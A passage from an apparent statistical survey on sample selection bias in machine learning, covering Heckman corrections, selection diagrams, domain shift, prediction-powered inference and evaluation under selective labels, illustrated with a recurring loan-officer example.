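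In one experiment, a model was trained to predict crime rates in American communities. Crime rates were hidden for training communities above a poverty cut-off, which left 976 of 1,395 with known rates. The model was then tested on 599 other communities, without regard to the cut-off. The correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.0923 to 0.0553. Another comparison used two models, one with Heckman's correction and one without, that both met a constraint during training on the difference in squared error between two groups. On test data, the difference was 0.0162 with the correction and 0.0612 without it.

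Du and colleagues go too far in saying that including λ makes the fairness constraint unbiased. When the constraint equalizes the groups' average predictions, it does so only for the selected cases, with λ included. Predictions for the whole population leave λ out, and the groups' unselected members may also have different features, so the groups' average predictions across the population may still differ.

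The analyst using Heckman's model also has to decide which of the variables that affect selection belong in the outcome equation. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* automates this choice. With 26 candidate variables there are about 67 million possible sets, so the method works in stages:

1. Give each variable a probability of entering the outcome equation, and adjust the probabilities to reduce the prediction error on the selected cases.
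2. Draw 1,000 sets of variables using those probabilities, and fit Heckman's model with each set.
3. Discard the sets whose estimate of ρ falls outside a range that the user has specified.
4. Keep the remaining set that fits the selected cases best, after an adjustment for the number of variables.

The table gives mean squared errors on test data for two tasks. The first is the crime task with the same poverty cut-off. The second is predicting the risk scores that a program called COMPAS gave to defendants in Florida, after training only on defendants with a violence score below 10. The robust method is a neural network designed for limited selection on observables.

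| Method | Crime | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0218 | 0.2568 |
| Robust neural network | 0.0212 | 0.2531 |
| Heckman's model with automatic choice | 0.0203 | 0.2504 |

The correction lowered the error by 7% in the first task and 2.5% in the second. For the risk scores, the error on the selected training cases was only 0.076, so the correction left nearly all of the gap in error between selected and test cases.

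The uncorrected error for crime, 0.0218, is also less than half of Du and colleagues' corrected error of 0.0553, although both experiments used the same cut-off and number of selected communities. If both measured crime on the same scale, the choice of features mattered far more than the correction did.

Choosing an instrument automatically doesn't show that it is valid. When the procedure drops a variable from the outcome equation, that variable remains in λ, which can absorb some of its effect on the outcome. A good fit among selected cases is therefore weak evidence for the exclusion restriction. The user also has to specify a range for ρ that excludes zero, which was 0.01 to 0.1 for crime and 0.3 to 0.5 for the risk scores. The method thus assumes both that hidden selection exists and roughly how strong it is.

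Both studies created selection with a cut-off on a recorded variable. A real lender's hidden reasons for refusing an applicant are unlikely to be so simple. A strict cut-off also leaves no selected cases on one side of it, so weighting by that variable is impossible.

### Removing the bias before training

Brewer and Carlson (2024) studied more flexible learning algorithms in *Addressing sample selection bias for machine learning methods*. In their simulations, selection on unobservables increased the prediction error of popular algorithms. Weighting often made the bias worse, and so did using variables that influence selection as predictors, as in the example with the two officers.

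Brewer and Carlson proposed two methods that use a control function to remove the effect of selection before training. The general idea is to estimate the correction term for each selected case and subtract it from the recorded outcome, leaving data on which any algorithm can train. In the earlier numerical example, this would mean subtracting 7.6 from the outcome of a case with a selection index of −1 and 1.4 from one with an index of 1. Both methods reduced the mean squared error in simulations. According to the abstract of their 2021 working paper, the improvement came in simulations with a high degree of selection, a condition the published abstract omits.

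A learning algorithm may drop the correction from the model. LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, sets many coefficients to zero, possibly including the control function's. Brewer and Carlson's replication files (2023) include a check on what changes when LASSO is forced to keep the control function. For their study of elections, they also used a penalty of this kind in the probit model for selection, which helps when there are many candidate variables.

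That study predicted the vote shares of incumbent state governors from earlier re-election bids. Forecasts that ignored selection on unobservables were substantially higher than those from the control function. Higher forecasts would make sense if governors who expect to do badly tend not to run again, because the record would then contain too many strong candidates. But nobody can observe the vote share of a governor who didn't run, so the comparison doesn't show which forecasts are more accurate.

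### Neural networks with a selection equation

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether Heckman's correction can fix a neural network's estimates of its own uncertainty as well as its predictions. Standard work on importance weighting, including the learning theory of Cortes and colleagues (2008), assumes selection on observables. Howe wanted to know how exact weights perform when that assumption is false.

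Howe started with a deep ensemble, in this case five networks trained separately from different random starting values. The average of their predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and the width of the interval around it depends on how much the networks' predictions differ and on the estimated noise in the outcome. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, which widens the interval. The interval does not widen to reflect bias from hidden selection, because all five networks learn the same wrong average outcome.

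Howe's two-step version follows Heckman's procedure but replaces the linear outcome equation with a network. The maximum likelihood version estimates the selection equation, the network and ρ together. Both versions use a linear selection equation, and the instrument appears only in that equation.

In the simulations, the true outcome was sin(1.5x) + 0.5x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95% at low values of x to 5% at high ones, and half of the 2,000 cases entered the training set. Howe measured performance on new, unselected cases where the chance of selection was 30% or less. The table gives the results with ρ = 0.9, averaged over eight runs. An ideal 90% interval would contain 90% of the outcomes.

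| Method | Instrument | Share of outcomes within the 90% interval | Bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble without correction | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble with exact weights | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step Heckman ensemble | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Two-step Heckman ensemble | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Maximum likelihood Heckman ensemble | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

With an instrument, the two-step correction removed almost all of the bias, and its intervals covered more outcomes than the weighted ensemble's in every run. Maximum likelihood did equally well, with 89.1% coverage. A network with the same structure but with ρ fixed at zero had only 69.3% coverage, so the improvement came from modelling the correlation between the errors. When ρ was zero in the simulated data, the uncorrected ensemble did not have this problem, even though the same region had just as little data.

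Exact weights did worse than no weights for the reason the two officers illustrate. Howe calculated them from each case's chance of selection given both x and the instrument, so the sampled cases that had been least likely to be selected got the largest weights. Weights based on x alone would be equal for all cases with the same x and would leave the bias roughly unchanged. The figure of 43.1% therefore partly reflects the choice of weights, but neither set of weights removes the bias.

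Reweighting can fix selection on unobservables if the weights depend on the outcome as well as the covariates, as the derivation above shows. Howe describes reweighting as structurally unable to do this, which is true only of weights computed from covariates alone. Heckman's model supplies outcome-dependent weights, because its likelihood contains the probability of selection given the outcome. Maity's exponential tilts are another attempt to estimate them.

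### The same networks without an instrument

Without the instrument, coverage fell to 40.3% for the two-step ensemble and 28.8% for the uncorrected one. The two-step intervals missed most of the outcomes they should have contained, so Howe's description of the method's decline as graceful is generous.

The uncorrected ensemble also did worse because removing the instrument makes the problem harder. In Howe's design, the instrument accounts for half of the random variation in selection at each value of x. It causes some cases to be included and others excluded for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which weakens the hidden selection. An instrument that accounted for much less of the variation would weaken it less and would also provide less information for the correction.

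The maximum likelihood result is more misleading, because a user who checked only its coverage would see 84.7%, close to the target, and think that the correction had worked. Its predictions were off by 0.582, more than one standard deviation of the noise, and it estimated ρ at 0.14 when the true value was 0.9. The data contained so little information about ρ that the five networks varied widely, which produced wide intervals that happened to contain most outcomes.

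Maximum likelihood can also fail when there is an instrument. A flexible network can absorb the correction early in training, which in one of Howe's trials lowered the estimate of ρ to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Howe fixed this by holding ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data, so that the network first learned the average outcome among selected cases. The model could then estimate the selection effect from differences between cases with the same x but different values of the instrument. Howe recommends the two-step method, which doesn't need this schedule, as the default. Greene's preference for maximum likelihood in linear models doesn't seem to carry over to neural networks.

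All of these simulations used jointly normal errors, as Heckman's model assumes. They show what the correction can do when its main assumption is true and a valid instrument is available.

### House prices, wine and benchmark scores

Howe's next test used real outcomes (California house prices and wine quality ratings) but selected the training cases artificially. Cases with high predicted values were less likely to enter the training data. Selection also depended on the residual, which is the part of the outcome a linear model could not predict, and on a random number that served as the instrument.

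Howe compared the methods by calibration error, the typical difference between the share of outcomes that intervals should contain and the share they actually contain. The table gives the results for the part of the data where selection was least likely, with the strength of hidden selection set to 0.8.

| Method | House prices | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step Heckman ensemble | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Gaussian process | 0.114 | 0.164 |
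| Network with random dropout | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| Ensemble without correction | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Ensemble with exact weights | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| Ensemble trained on all cases | 0.026 | 0.049 |

The Heckman ensemble was the best method that trained only on selected outcomes, and exact weights were again the worst. A Gaussian process, which fits smooth curves and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, sometimes matched the Heckman ensemble's coverage in this region by widening its intervals everywhere. In the well-sampled region, its intervals contained 98% of house prices instead of the intended 90%.

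Even after correction, the Heckman ensemble's 90% intervals contained only 77.5% of the outcomes for house prices and 64.1% for wine. Selection doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because the ensemble trained on all the wine data also covered too few outcomes. Howe's networks assume normal noise with the same spread for every case, which doesn't fit these data. However, the instrument was valid by construction, an advantage few analysts have.

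Howe also applied the linear version of Heckman's model to benchmark scores for AI systems. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, so published tables may leave out disappointing scores. The data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected such results until it closed in 2025. For each kind of task, Howe took the eight most frequently reported benchmarks and modelled both the score and the decision to report it. The same variables appeared in both equations, so there was no instrument.

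In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ went to 1 or −1, the same failure that Stata's manual illustrates with simulated data. The other estimates were unstable too. One pair of image benchmarks gave 0.87, which would mean that researchers tend to report unusually good scores, but machine translation gave −0.90, which would mean the opposite. Howe presents these fits as a warning and suggests finding an instrument, such as a conference's page limit or a benchmark's release date. The release date seems weaker, because newer systems would be more likely to have scores on newer benchmarks and also tend to score better.

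### Tests on naturally selected data

Most of this evidence comes from artificial selection, in which researchers start with complete data, hide some outcomes by a rule they wrote themselves, and check the predictions against the hidden outcomes. Recent medical studies take the same approach. *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare* used synthetic and semi-synthetic data and found a large drop in performance between the study population and the target population. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) treats All of Us, an American health research data set, as the whole population and draws biased samples from it with a logistic formula. The researchers did the same with a political survey to predict who voted in the 2024 election, and their method detected the bias they had introduced.

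When selection occurs naturally, the true outcomes of the excluded cases are unknown. Howe also fitted Heckman's model to medical spending in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, an American study in which 4,281 of 5,574 records had a usable outcome. The estimate of ρ was 0.74. Because the model had no instrument, this estimate depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, and Howe doesn't claim that the estimate is right. A convincing test would need outcomes for cases that the usual process would have excluded, such as the loans that Monedo approved at random.

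None of these studies compares a Heckman-type correction directly with a graph-based one. The result would depend largely on which variables the data contained. The two corrections should largely agree if the data recorded the traits that link selection with the outcome, but Heckman's method would have the advantage if the data contained only an instrument. Using the instrument as the privileged variable in repeated regression would increase the bias. In the example with the two officers, it would give 80.3%, the same as exact weights.

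## What changes when the model is used on a different population?

The corrections described so far apply to the population the sample came from. A bank may also want to use its model on people the same officer has approved, or in a city where it has never lent. The same loan book can help with all three tasks, but the right prediction differs between them.

Suppose the bank opens a branch in a new city. In the lower income band, only 30% of applicants impress the loan officer, compared with 50% in the old city. Nothing else is different. The officer still lends to 80% of those who impress and 20% of the rest, and the two groups still repay at rates of 90% and 60%. Of 1,000 applicants in this band in the new city, 690 would repay if they all received loans. The officer lends to 380, and 300 of those repay.

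| Who the predictions are for | Repayment rate | What the bank needs besides the old loan book |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the old city | 84% | Nothing |
| All applicants in the old city | 75% | The share of old applicants who impress |
| Borrowers in the new city | 79% | The share of new borrowers who impress |
| All applicants in the new city | 69% | The share of new applicants who impress |

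A model trained on income and the old loan book predicts 84% for everyone in the band. That is 15 points too high for all applicants in the new city. Selection accounts for 9 of those points and the change of population for the other 6, so correcting for selection alone leaves an error of 6 points.

### When correcting for selection does harm

If the officer stays and the model scores only approved applicants, the uncorrected model is the better choice. The corrected model predicts a 75% repayment rate for a group in which 84% repay. With outcomes coded as 0 and 1, its mean squared error among old-city borrowers is 0.1425, compared with 0.1344 for the uncorrected model. Among all old-city applicants, the corrected model has the lower error, 0.1875 compared with 0.1956.

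This small difference can reverse a lending decision. A bank that needs 80% repayment to break even would turn away all of these approved applicants if it relied on the corrected model, even though lending to them is profitable.

The same applies to Heckman's model, where predictions for selected cases need the λ term.

### What Heckman's model carries over

If only the approval rule changes, an analyst using Heckman's model can keep the outcome equation and recompute λ for the new rule. For example, suppose a lender accepts 16% of cases with an index of −1. With ρσ = 5, the outcomes of the accepted cases average 7.6 above xβ. If the lender relaxes its standards to accept half of such cases, the average falls to 4.0 above xβ, and the newly accepted cases average only 2.3 above it. The analyst can calculate these figures from the model before seeing any outcomes under the new rule, but can't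 get them from a graph if the traits behind the decision are unrecorded.

The calculation assumes that the new rule gives the same weight to the same unrecorded traits. If the bank replaces the officer with a score based on recorded features, ρ becomes zero and xβ is the right prediction for whoever gets a loan. If a new officer notices different traits, ρ would be different, and the old data contain no information about its new value.

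The outcome equation may not hold in the new population. A different mix of features does no harm if the equation is correct at every value of x. But β could change, for example in a recession, and so could the distribution of the errors. The error distribution changes in the new city if the bank doesn't record the officer's impressions, which are then part of ε. Because the new city has fewer impressive applicants, ε no longer averages zero, and even a perfect correction for selection gives 75% instead of 69%.

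Recomputing the selection term makes the prediction for borrowers worse. The officer approves 38% of the band in the new city, down from 50% in the old one. In Heckman's model, a lower approval rate at the same x means a stricter rule and therefore better borrowers. With the correlation of 0.35 that fits the old city, the version for two-valued outcomes predicts that repayment among borrowers will rise from 84% to about 86%. It instead falls to 79%, because the officer is no stricter than before and the applicants are less likely to repay. The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish a stricter rule from less reliable applicants.

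### Marking where two populations differ

Hünermund and Bareinboim describe the selection diagram, a type of graph that Pearl and Bareinboim introduced for this problem in 2011. It consists of the causal graph that the two populations share, plus a square node with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. A variable's mechanism is the function that produces it from its direct causes, together with the distribution of its unmeasured causes.

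The name "selection diagram" is confusing because the square nodes mark which population a case belongs to, not whether it enters the sample. Arrows therefore only point out of these nodes, whereas they only point into the selection indicator in the graphs of Bareinboim and colleagues. Researchers often label both S, but D (for "difference") is a clearer label for the square nodes.

Each missing arrow represents an assumption. If the analyst draws no arrow from D to repayment, they assume that applicants with the same income and traits repay at the same rate in both cities. Drawing arrows from D to every variable would avoid such assumptions, but then nothing learned in one city would apply in the other.

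In the loan example, D points only to W, the trait the officer notices. Let P* stand for frequencies in the new city. The repayment rate there is the average of P*(y | x, w), weighted by P*(w | x). Income and W together block the path D → W → Y, so P*(y | x, w) equals P(y | x, w), which the old loan book gives without bias:

P*(y | x) = Σ_w P(y | x, w, S=1) P*(w | x) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.69.

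This is the formula from Theorem 2 with weights from the new city. The bank needs the incomes and impressions of applicants in the new city, but no repayment records from there. To predict for borrowers in that city, it uses the share of them who impressed, 63%, and gets 79%.

If D pointed to repayment, nothing could block that arrow, and the bank would need outcomes from the new city. It would also need them if it had never recorded W. The trait would then be an unmeasured cause of repayment whose distribution differs between the cities, so D would have to point to repayment.

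Hünermund and Bareinboim credit Pearl and Bareinboim with first studying when a prediction such as P(y | x) can be carried over to a population where the analyst observes only some of the variables. In 2019, Correa and Bareinboim gave a complete algorithm for this task.

The approach also works for experiments. Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss a programme that gave schools in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai, an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. The effect on maths was similar in both cities, but the effect on language was weaker in Mumbai, where families were wealthier and children already read better. If family income (Z) is the only relevant difference, the result of the programme (X) in Mumbai is

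P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where the first factor comes from the experiment in Vadodara and the second is the distribution of income in Mumbai. The formula fails if income and achievement share a hidden cause, because holding income fixed then opens the path D → income ← hidden cause → achievement.

The earlier credit-score example has a similar path, D → family wealth → score ← thrift → repayment. In a population where 80% of people come from wealthy families instead of 50%, only 63% of high scorers would repay, down from 69%. Thrift is equally common in both populations and affects repayment in the same way, but a high score is weaker evidence of thrift in the wealthier one. The repayment rate among high scorers in the lender's biased records was also 63%, because 80% of the people in those records came from wealthy families.

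| What differs in the new population | Heckman's model, impressions unrecorded | Reweighting from a graph, impressions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of incomes | xβ still holds if the equation has the right form | Rates at each income still hold |
| How strict the officer is | xβ still holds, and the analyst recomputes λ for borrowers | Rates for all applicants still hold, and the analyst reweights for borrowers |
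| Share of applicants who impress | xβ is wrong | The analyst reweights with the new share |
| How income or the trait affects repayment | The analyst needs new outcomes | The analyst needs new outcomes |

### Do causal features predict better in new populations?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied natural differences between populations in five tabular data sets, using 86,000 model configurations. The most common difference was in P(y | x), the relation between features and outcome. Importance weighting based on the features can't fix this. A graph can help if the analyst has recorded the variable responsible for the change, as the bank does with W.

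A popular alternative is to train only on the direct causes of the outcome. In theory, a model that uses all of them has the lowest possible worst-case error if the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same and the features can shift by any amount. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covered several populations, or "domains", so they could train a model on some and test it on another.

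Each task had a short list of features that almost certainly affect the outcome and a longer list of features that arguably do. For diabetes, the short list contained sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only on the longer list, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure was on neither, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. This is partly because the short lists of features left out so much information. They contained 8 of 54 features for predicting who votes and 5 of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital. In seven tasks, the models trained on the short lists did little more than predict the most common outcome.

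The results on how much accuracy models lose between domains are harder to explain away, since stability is supposed to be the advantage of causal features. In seven tasks, the loss was significantly smaller with all features than with the short list. The short list did better only for hospital deaths, where its model predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks that had effects of the outcome among their features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Methods designed to find stable relations, such as invariant risk minimization, did no better than ordinary models trained on the longer list.

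Nastl and Hardt think that their results are consistent with the theory but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at the three data sets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. That relation barely changed for many of the other features. Either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured causes.

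Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal model performed better. They generated the outcome from one "causal" feature and several "non-causal" ones, then reversed the effect of the non-causal features in the test data. But both kinds of feature enter their equation for the outcome in the same way, so the simulation shows the value of features with stable effects and provides little evidence about the value of causal ones.

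*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change to hidden causes. If an unmeasured variable affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs between populations, all the relations among the recorded variables may change. In one of the paper's simulations, Y rises with X within every population, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable improves the predictions, even if that feature has no effect on the outcome.

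In the loan example without selection, a model trained on the outcomes of all the old applicants, but without W as a feature, predicts a repayment rate of 75%, which is 6 points too high in the new city. Adding a feature that has no effect on repayment but matches W for 90% of applicants, such as a neatly completed form, reduces this error. The model then predicts 87% for applicants with neat forms and 63% for the rest. Only 34% of forms in the new city are neat, so the average prediction there falls to 71%, which is 2 points too high. Dropping the feature because it isn't a cause of repayment would triple the error.

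Nastl and Hardt offer a simpler explanation for the success of models that use all features. They argue that if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. Selection that depends on the outcome also reweights the data, but it can change the best prediction. If people who repay are four times as likely to enter the records as people who default, a true repayment rate of 40% appears as 73%, and the best guess for each applicant changes from default to repayment.

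These studies give an analyst little reason to drop a useful feature just because it doesn't cause the outcome. They don't test the reweighting formula, which requires the analyst to say which mechanisms differ and to measure the variables involved.

### Bounds for a population without outcomes

Even without data on impressions in the new city, the bank can use the diagram to conclude that the repayment rate there lies between the 60% for applicants who don't impress and the 90% for those who do. If the bank is confident that no more than half of the new applicants impress, the upper limit falls to 75%, and lending to the whole band would lose money.

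*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a general method for finding the highest error a classifier could have in any target population that fits the selection diagram and the data from the source populations.

One of their examples has ten binary causes. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1, except that a hidden factor reverses it 20% of the time. In the source populations, a feature W shows almost perfectly whether this reversal happened, but in the target population W is random. Another feature, Z, copies the outcome 90% of the time and copies W the other 10%. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

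| Features used | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the lowest error in the source populations is no better than guessing in the target. A classifier that uses only causes of the outcome is stable across populations but wrong a fifth of the time. The best classifier for the target uses an effect of the outcome.

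To find the worst case, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network. Mechanisms that the diagram treats as the same in two populations share one network. Among networks that reproduce the source data, the method searches for those that make the classifier's error in the target population as high as possible. A second algorithm retrains the classifier on the worst population found so far and repeats the search until the error stops rising.

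In this example, the search found a worst-case error of 90% for the classifier that uses W and 5% for the one that uses Z. Both figures are too low. The diagram allows W and the causes to change freely, so W could incorrectly indicate the reversal nearly every time, and the first classifier's error would then be close to 100%. W could also differ from the outcome nearly every time, and since Z copies W in 10% of cases, the second classifier's error could approach 10%. The method is guaranteed to find the true limit only with unlimited data and a perfect search, and an incomplete search underestimates the worst-case error.

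Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested their method on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was five or higher. The digits were red or green, and the colour matched the answer in 90% of images from one source and 80% from the other. If that link could change in the target, the estimated worst-case error was 95% for ordinary training and 65% for invariant risk minimization. It was about 25% for their method, the same as for a classifier trained on greyscale images. They point out that the comparison isn't direct, because only their method was given the diagram, which marked colour as unreliable.

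### A few outcomes from the new population

A bank that starts lending in a new city will soon have some repayment records from there. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied how much causal knowledge helps once an analyst has a few outcomes from the target population. For linear regression, they found that the benefit depends on how far apart the candidate models are in the target population.

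In their main example, the outcome has two causes and two effects. Both causes and one of the effects shift by an amount t between the populations, while the mechanism of the other effect stays the same. The table gives the mean squared error in the target population for models trained on plentiful data from the source population.

| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
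| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model that uses all the features is best until t reaches about 1.2. This fits Nastl and Hardt's results if the differences between their domains were mostly mild. The model that uses only causes is never the best, because the stable effect always adds information.

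An analyst who knows the graph but not the size of the shift can use the target outcomes to choose between models. Kostin and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Train a model on the source data for each set of features that might be stable, and one on all the features.
2. Train another model on half of the target outcomes alone, and discard any source model whose predictions are too far from it. If none are left, use the target model.
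3. Combine the remaining models using the other half of the target outcomes, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat.

The method needs a minimum number of target outcomes to work at all. Above that minimum, the number needed to choose between two candidate models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the target population. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably choose with fewer. Picking the model with the lowest error on the target outcomes may require a number proportional to 1/Δ². A large shift makes Δ large, so a few outcomes are enough to reject a model that relies on unstable features.

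They simulated the example with only four or eight target outcomes. At small shifts, the procedure did about as well as the model with all four features, whether or not it started with any causal knowledge. At large shifts, it matched the model with the stable effect, even when the candidates were all possible sets of features. Causal knowledge made the most difference at intermediate shifts. With four outcomes, the procedure could not reliably reject the unstable models at those shifts, and it did worse the more candidates it started with.

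Stable feature sets may be hard to find in real data. In gene-expression data with many unmeasured causes, no feature set passed a test of stability across the source populations. Kostin and colleagues had to start from all 512 possible sets, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

Their guarantees also require the target outcomes to be a random sample from the target population. The bank's first records from the new city would cover only borrowers, 79% of whom repay. A model chosen to fit those records would predict the right repayment rate for borrowers there, but its prediction would be 10 percentage points too high for applicants in general.

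## How can a correction be checked when the test data are selected too?

A correct adjustment for selection can score worse than no adjustment when both are tested on held-out loans from the bank's own book. In the lower income band, the uncorrected model has a lower error among borrowers than the model that gets the right rate for all applicants. A larger test set would only make the uncorrected model's lead more certain.

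### Scoring models on selected cases

Boeken and colleagues measured this effect in their wavy-curve example, where they knew every outcome. They scored each model in three ways on 500 new test sets. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Model | All test cases | Selected cases only | Selected cases, exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.07 | 7.56 | 16.19 |
| Repeated regression | 8.81 | 8.13 | 8.50 |
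| Importance weighting | 40.42 | 8.40 | 22.22 |
| True curve | 8.03 | 7.78 | 7.87 |

On selected cases, the uncorrected model had a lower error than even the true curve, although its error across all cases was three times as large. Exact weights ranked the four models correctly but understated the uncorrected model's error by a third. They can't make up for the lack of data at values of X where the sample has almost no selected cases.

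In the 27,500 simulated data sets, the weighted test error ranked the models in the wrong order even when the weights were exact. It was 0.91 for the uncorrected model and 1.25 for repeated regression, although repeated regression was more accurate across all cases.

An analyst could instead fill in the missing test outcomes with pseudo-labels. In simulations scored this way, repeated regression had an error of 0.60 and a model trained on all the outcomes had an error of 1.63, even though the model trained on all the outcomes was actually twice as accurate. The comparison is circular because repeated regression trains on pseudo-labels from the same source. Boeken and colleagues conclude that a random sample with both features and outcomes would be a much more reliable test.

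### What each framework can test

The bank can't test whether repayment is independent of approval given the features, because it has no repayment records for refused applicants. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing the features of cases with and without outcomes, but the features can match even when repayment rates differ. In the lower band, borrowers and refused applicants have the same income, yet 84% of the borrowers and 66% of the refused applicants would repay.

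Heckman's test of the coefficient on λ needs only the outcomes of selected cases, but it assumes that the rest of the model is right. Without an instrument, a curved outcome equation can produce the same result as selection bias. A small coefficient with a large standard error doesn't rule out selection bias.

A causal graph implies independences that an analyst can test if the data include all the variables involved. In the credit-score example, suppose the lender's records include both family wealth and thrift. The graph implies that, in these records, family wealth and thrift are unrelated, and scores don't predict repayment among equally thrifty people. If either implication is false, the graph is wrong.

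The graph can pass both tests and still be wrong about selection. Suppose people who default are half as likely to enter the records as people who repay, whatever their family's wealth. Both independences still hold exactly, but the repayment rate in the records rises from 60% to 75%. External data on thrift would reveal the error, because thrifty people would make up 59% of the records and 50% of the population, while the graph implies equal shares.

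An instrument provides a more direct test for both frameworks. If the recorded features explain selection, the strict and lenient officers' borrowers should repay at the same rate. With 1,000 applicants per officer, the difference between 84% and 76.7% is more than three standard errors. With 100 each, it is about one standard error, so the test would probably miss it. The test also relies on the exclusion restriction.

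### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a recent method for combining a few measured outcomes with a model's predictions for many other cases. To estimate an average, it adds two terms:

average prediction for unlabelled cases + average of (outcome − prediction) for labelled cases.

The second term corrects the model's errors, so the estimate is valid even if the model is poor. But the standard method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample. Suppose a model predicts the same repayment rate c for everyone in the lower income band. The first term is c and the second is 84% − c, so the estimate is 84% whatever the value of c.

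Song and colleagues tested several versions of the method on 46,418 American locations with known house prices and predictions from satellite images. They estimated how prices relate to income, night-time lights and road length. When they chose 1,000 labelled locations at random, the standard method gave essentially unbiased estimates, with narrower confidence intervals than they got from analysing the labelled locations alone.

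They then made locations above the 60th or 80th percentile of price 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label. All five prediction-powered methods gave biased estimates, as did the ordinary regression on labelled cases, and the bias generally grew with the strength of the selection. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the ordinary regression for comparison, but its agreement with a prediction-powered method would not show that either is unbiased here, because both rely on the same unrepresentative labels.

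In another of their experiments, the prediction model was trained on the same 1,000 labelled cases that the analysis used, and 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time for three of the four coefficients. Training the model on separate data raised coverage to about 90%. However, separate data don't help with selection if the same process selected them.

### Comparing decision-makers

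Computer scientists call the lending problem "selective labels", a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it while advising a company that made small loans. The company could use past records to test a model's decision to refuse a loan that an officer had granted, but not its decision to grant one that an officer had refused.

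Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, uses differences between decision-makers who receive similar cases at random. Suppose a model ranks applicants in the lower income band by whether they completed the form neatly, which matches the officer's impression for 90% of applicants. To compare the model with the strict officer, the bank would do the following:

1. Take the 1,000 applicants assigned to the lenient officer, who lent to 900 of them.
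2. Remove the borrowers the model ranks as riskiest until 500 remain, which is how many the strict officer approved.
3. Count the defaults among those 500. There are about 65, compared with 80 among the strict officer's borrowers.

If the model had chosen 500 of the 1,000 applicants itself, 65 would have defaulted. The estimate is so close to this number because the lenient officer refused only 10 of the applicants the model would have chosen.

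Contraction can't evaluate a model that approves more people than the most lenient officer. It also tests only a model's decisions, so two models that rank applicants identically get the same result, even if one predicts an 84% probability of repayment and the other 75%.

D'Amour explains a more general analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that a randomized trial can compare two human decision-makers exactly. Of every 1,000 applicants, the lenient officer grants 270 more loans that borrowers repay and 130 more that end in default. If the bank needs 80% repayment to break even, each default cancels the profit on four good loans, so the strict officer does better. The bank can work this out without knowing how many applicants would have repaid overall, because that number is the same for both officers' applicants.

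For a model that has never been used for real decisions, the analysis gives only a range. Combining the two officers' records narrows that range if one officer has more repaid loans and the other has more defaults. Here the lenient officer has more of both, so adding the strict officer's records does not narrow it further.

### When can officers' differences give an exact answer?

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of officers as an instrument and give a formula for the repayment rate among all applicants. With Z standing for the officer, it is

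P(Y=1 | x) = Cov(SY, Z | x) / Cov(S, Z | x),

where Cov is the covariance and SY equals 1 only for a loan that the borrower repaid. With two officers, the formula divides the difference in repaid loans per applicant by the difference in approval rates:

(0.69 − 0.42) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 67.5%.

The right answer is 75%. The formula gives the repayment rate of the extra people the lenient officer approves, which matches the rate for all applicants only if those extra people are typical. Chen and colleagues' precise condition is that, among applicants with the same features, the officer's effect on approval is uncorrelated with the chance of repayment. In the loan example, moving to the lenient officer raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points for applicants who impress and by 60 points for those who don't.

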